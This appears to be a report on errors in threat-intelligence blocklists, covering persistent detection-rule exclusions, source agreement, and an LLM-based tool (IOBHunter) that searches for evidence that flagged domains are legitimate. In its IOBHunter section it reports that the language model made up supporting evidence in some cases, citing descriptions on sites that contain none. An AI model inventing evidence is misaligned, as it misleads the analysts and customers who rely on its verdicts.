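If the vendor had never blocked any domain on the Tranco allowlist, it would have avoided six known errors but also left at least 14 malicious domains and eight hacked sites unblocked. The same check found 4,338 errors in total, so the allowlist would have prevented about one in 700.

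### Exceptions that stay for years

When a block disrupts someone's work, the quickest fix is a local exception. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) measured what happens to exceptions of this kind afterwards in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules, which are standing searches that raise an alert when a log entry matches a pattern. If a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers add an exclusion, such as one for a backup program that behaves a little like ransomware.

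Over nine years and 8,234 revisions, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Dhananjeyan and U used a program to identify the changes. One of them checked a sample by hand and found that 83% of the additions the program had identified were genuine. Errors of that size could shift the ratio somewhat but are unlikely to reverse it.

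Dhananjeyan and U suggest that exclusions last because maintainers usually reconsider a rule after it raises an alert, and an exclusion prevents the alert. Maintainers were no quicker to revisit an exclusion when the rule it applied to was the only one covering a particular attack technique.

The exclusions weaken detection because attackers can often arrange to fit them. Among those that named a file's location, 64.1% would cover any ordinary program with the right filename. In October 2022, maintainers exempted everything in the Program Files folders from a rule that watches for a step ransomware takes before encrypting a disk. They left a comment asking users to replace the folder exemption with exemptions for the specific programs they needed. The folder exemption was still there three and a half years later, and everyone who downloads the rule receives it.

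An allowlist entry has the same weakness, although detection rules aren't blocklists and volunteers maintaining a public collection may behave differently from a company's security team. If the hospital exempts parcel-invoices.example and attackers hack the billing firm's site two years later, the block will protect every subscriber except the hospital.

A long-lasting exclusion can be correct, since a billing firm that is honest now will probably still be honest in three years. Dhananjeyan and U could not tell which exclusions were wrong, because that depends on what each organisation runs. They recommend giving every exclusion an expiry or review date, and starting reviews with the 12.3% of file exclusions that are both broad and easy for an attacker to match.

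### Waiting for another source to agree

A sharing community can hold back an entry until another source supports it. The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group with more than 4,000 members, used an automated check on VirusTotal to decide which of the domains its members submitted would reach its blocklist. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) found that this kept the false positive rate low, but the check was so strict that members' submissions often failed to reach the list.

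Only 1.4% to 3.6% of the coalition's blocklist concerned COVID-19, and much of the rest was general abuse such as phishing, for which other defences already existed. Existing abuse detection services had already identified 58.4% of all the domains on the list when the coalition added them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. The members were therefore most useful on COVID-19 domains, which the check largely kept off the list. Some of the rejected submissions must have been wrong, so not every rejection lost the coalition a good entry.

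Requiring agreement between ordinary feeds would have an even greater downside. The two leading paid services compared earlier shared so few indicators that a subscriber who waited for both to list an indicator would discard nearly all indicators and receive the rest weeks late. Agreement also adds little evidence if the second source copied the first.

There is no accepted minimum number of sources that must flag a domain before it is treated as malicious. Some customers who complained to Liu and colleagues' vendor argued that a domain must be harmless because only one to three of VirusTotal's engines flagged it. Others pointed out that no engine did, although VirusTotal missed a notable number of domains that the vendor's other feeds had caught. To tell a hacked website from a false positive, the vendor treats flags from more than five engines as solid evidence of malicious activity. A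 subscriber could reasonably require fewer sources for a feed that only raises alerts than for one that blocks.

### Looking for evidence that a domain is legitimate

Most detectors look only for signs that a domain is malicious. Liu and colleagues' tool, IOBHunter, looks for "indicators of benignity", their term for web pages that connect a domain to a legitimate organisation or application.

The difficulty is that attackers can write web pages too. IOBHunter therefore accepts a page only if it can trace a chain of trust back to a government website. Suppose the vendor flags parcel-invoices.example:

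1. The tool searches the web for the domain, and a language model reads the results. It finds the billing firm in the member directory of a trade association.
2. The model checks that the association controls the directory and that members of the public can't add entries themselves.
3. The tool then searches for the association and finds a government page that describes it as a recognised industry body. The chain is complete, and the tool reports that the domain is legitimate.

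If the tool finds no government page, it repeats the search for the site that vouched for the previous one, up to three rounds by default. It ignores social media because anyone can post there.

Liu and colleagues first tested IOBHunter on old complaints for which the web contained some favourable evidence. Using GPT-4o, it had a precision of 99.22% and a recall of 68.4% (their summary gives 68.6%). That precision is only slightly higher than the 99.0% a tool would have scored by calling every domain legitimate, because the vendor had accepted 66,639 of the complaints in the test set and rejected only 669. IOBHunter found trusted evidence for 359 of the rejected complaints, more than half.

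In 336 of those 359 cases, however, the tool's result on ownership was correct. The site had a legitimate owner but attackers had hacked it, and the vendor was right to keep blocking it. A tool like this can identify who owns a site but not whether the site is safe today, so the vendor has to check separately for malicious activity before lifting a block.

The deployment in March and April 2025 was a better test, because it covered everything the vendor flagged. Liu and colleagues first removed domains that matched known attack campaigns, which reduced 15.1 million names to about 1.07 million. IOBHunter reported trusted evidence for 6,571 of these. They were the 4,338 false positives and 2,051 hacked sites already mentioned, plus 182 cases in which the evidence was wrong, mainly because the model had made it up. In 15 of those 182 cases, it cited nonexistent descriptions on sites such as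 ScamAdviser.

The tool ran in "shadow mode", recording its conclusions without changing any verdict, and people decided which blocks to lift. If the vendor had instead lifted blocks automatically after correctly setting aside the hacked sites, it would have unblocked 4,520 domains, 182 of them (4%) without valid evidence. Even if all 182 were malicious, 4% is below the hospital's 9% threshold, so automatic unblocking would have been the right policy. This result depends on the vendor correctly setting aside the hacked sites, which were almost half as common as the errors.

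The search costs more than the language model. Liu and colleagues put the model's cost at $74 to $2,300 per million domains, depending on which model is used, while Google's search service charged $35 per thousand requests. One search for each of the 1.07 million domains would cost about $37,000, or $8.60 per confirmed error, and some domains need several searches. A search took 36 seconds on average, so a vendor could run the check before publishing a verdict with little delay.

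The biggest limitation is coverage, because the search returned nothing useful for about 98.5% of the domains it checked. Empty results are normal for attackers' domains, but also for a small firm's mail server or a site that only a few customers use. A billing firm known only through its Facebook page would get no help. In the test on old complaints, 13,443 of the 21,048 cases that IOBHunter missed had favourable evidence on social media. Attackers could also buy an expired domain and benefit from the previous owner's reputation. The vendor could partly prevent this by watching for registration changes.

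### Scores, labels and cited evidence

A subscriber needs an estimate of $p$ to use the decision rule, and the confidence field in a STIX indicator looks like one. A score of 80 lies between the hospital's two thresholds, so it matters whether 80% of the producer's entries with that score are correct. Checking a sample of 100 would give the hospital an estimate accurate to about eight percentage points either way. At five minutes per entry, that would take an analyst a full day for one score from one producer, and the analyst still couldn't tell whether some of the entries were correct.

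Labelling machine-made verdicts would be cheaper. A producer could label each entry that no person had reviewed, and the hospital could raise alerts for those entries while blocking the rest. But labelling is voluntary, and an honest producer might lose subscribers to a competitor that left the label out. A "reviewed by a human" label could also appear on entries that got little scrutiny, such as when one employee approves 300 in a morning. None of the research so far measures whether labels reduce wrong blocks.

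There is better evidence that people need the reasons behind an entry. Liu and colleagues think the vendor's researchers take longer over complaints about entries from public feeds because those entries usually arrive without context. In about 7% of complaints, the customer simply asked to see the evidence. The vendor doesn't permanently store its researchers' reasons for accepting or rejecting a complaint, so researchers may have to investigate the same question again.

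AI analysts could produce that record as they work. In October, Cloudflare (2026) described such a design for Managed Defense, a service in which AI agents examine customers' security alerts. Ordinary software collects the evidence in fixed steps, the models reason about it, and the agents send recommendations to human analysts.

Separating the two jobs makes invented evidence easier to catch. If a model has to cite an item that the software collected, a simple program can confirm that the item exists, and would reject a description of a domain that appears on no page. The model could still draw the wrong conclusion from a real item. Koi Security did find meetingtv.us in the code it analysed, so a citation would have passed this check. But the citation would have let the next reader look at the code and ask whether the domain belonged to a sponsor.

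Cloudflare's products differ in how much checking a finding gets before it becomes a rule. *Introducing Threat Signals* (2026), published eight days before Cloudflare described the Managed Defense design, announces a tool that automatically reads public threat reports, extracts their indicators and connects the information to customers' firewall rules. The tool is free to every account. It can read a report such as Koi's much faster than a person can, but a customer who lets its output trigger blocks would take on the report's errors as well as the tool's own.

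### Alerts and human review

The simplest way to avoid a wrong block is to raise an alert and let a person decide. But security teams already have more alerts than they can read. Dhananjeyan and U cite measurements from one security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about two to 13 a day, were true attacks. Another 49% of the alerts correctly matched activity that had an ordinary business explanation. In a centre like that, an entry that only raises an alert may get no attention.

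Alerts work better as a trial period for a new feed. Before switching blocking on, the subscriber can see which of its users' ordinary destinations the feed would have blocked. Liu and colleagues recommend more than four months of real use before judging a detector, because complaints arrive slowly. A subscriber that follows this advice goes without the feed's protection for those months.

A large vendor cannot review every entry before publication. At one minute per domain, reviewing the 1.6 million domains flagged each day by the vendor in Liu and colleagues' study would take more than 3,300 people working eight-hour shifts. Most of that work would be pointless, because many of the domains are unregistered. Excluding those reduces the number of reviewers to about 520, and also excluding domains that match known campaigns reduces it to about 36.

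Subscribers could cut the work further by reviewing only the entries their users run into. The three blocklists Plonka and colleagues tested in Wisconsin together matched roughly 440 names a day, which one person could check in a working day at a minute each. A minute is enough to notice that a domain belongs to a local supplier, but not to investigate a careful attacker.

### The case for speed

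Checks take time, and attackers are getting faster. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reported on 24 November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen such a rise since September. The agency said that AI was increasing attackers' speed, scale and persistence while lowering their costs, and that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. It had already judged these effects highly likely in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026), part of its annual review. In December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) described progress in AI as changing the risk calculation for every organisation.

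More frequent or faster attacks strengthen the case for automatic blocking. If a larger share of domains is malicious, a detector with the same error rates will produce a list with a smaller share of mistakes. If an attack finishes sooner, a review the next morning prevents less of the damage.

Blocklists are only one defence. The NCSC said in its warning that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new. Earlier in November, its chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed the expected rise in incidents on vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for too long (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). An organisation loses less when a malicious domain gets through if it has fixed those weaknesses or limited how far an intruder can get with a single stolen password. Cloudflare recommends the second precaution on the grounds that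 no system catches everything. Both precautions lower $C_2$ in the decision rule, so the organisation can ask for better evidence before it blocks.

The need for speed is also a much stronger argument against checking before a block than against checking afterwards. Suppose a wrong block costs 50, including the billing firm's losses, a missed threat costs 10, and a review costs 2 and is always correct. Suppose also that an analyst reviews the entry the next day. By then, an unblocked malicious domain has done half its damage, but a wrong block has done only a twentieth, because losing a day of business is minor compared with losing a customer for months. The table shows the average cost of each policy.

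| Policy | 10% likely to be malicious | 50% likely | 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block, never review | 45 | 25 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Alert, review the next day | 2.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Block, review the next day | 4.25 | 3.25 | 2.25 |

Blocking at once and reviewing the next day is the cheapest policy for the two more suspicious domains. If attackers act so fast that 90% of the damage happens before the review, alerting first becomes worse than doing nothing, but the cost of blocking first doesn't change. The numbers are invented, and the result would be different if a wrong block stopped a hospital from receiving laboratory results for a day. For most domains, though, an attack does its damage early, while the damage from a wrong block builds up slowly.

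The hospital has little reason to adopt this policy by itself. A wrong block costs it only 1 unit and a review costs 2, so reviewing is never worthwhile. The publisher or vendor is in a better position to do the review, because it can correct the entry for every subscriber at once. Some companies already keep people involved in services they market as fast. *Cloudflare and CrowdStrike Bring AI Agents Into the Cyber Defense Fight* (Mboizi, 2026) describes a Cloudflare service that uses OpenAI's models to find software flaws and write fixes, and that deploys protections against active threats only with human approval.

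### Blocks that expire

Nobody will review most entries, so it matters that they expire. If the vendor's verdicts had expired after 120 days unless a detector flagged the domain again, about half of the complaints that Liu and colleagues studied might have been unnecessary. A 30-day limit would have prevented up to 77%. Only 49 customers complained specifically that a detection was out of date, but all of them were right.

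Letting old blocks expire would unblock some threats that are still active. In 1,281 of the 2,418 complaints the vendor rejected, the domain was still involved in malicious activity when the customer complained. A short expiry period would also help attackers who leave a domain idle until the block lapses.

A vendor with its own detectors can reduce this risk by renewing an entry whenever it sees new malicious activity. An aggregator that only republishes other people's findings has no new observations of its own, so it would have to ask the original source whether the evidence still holds. It can do that only if it recorded the source.
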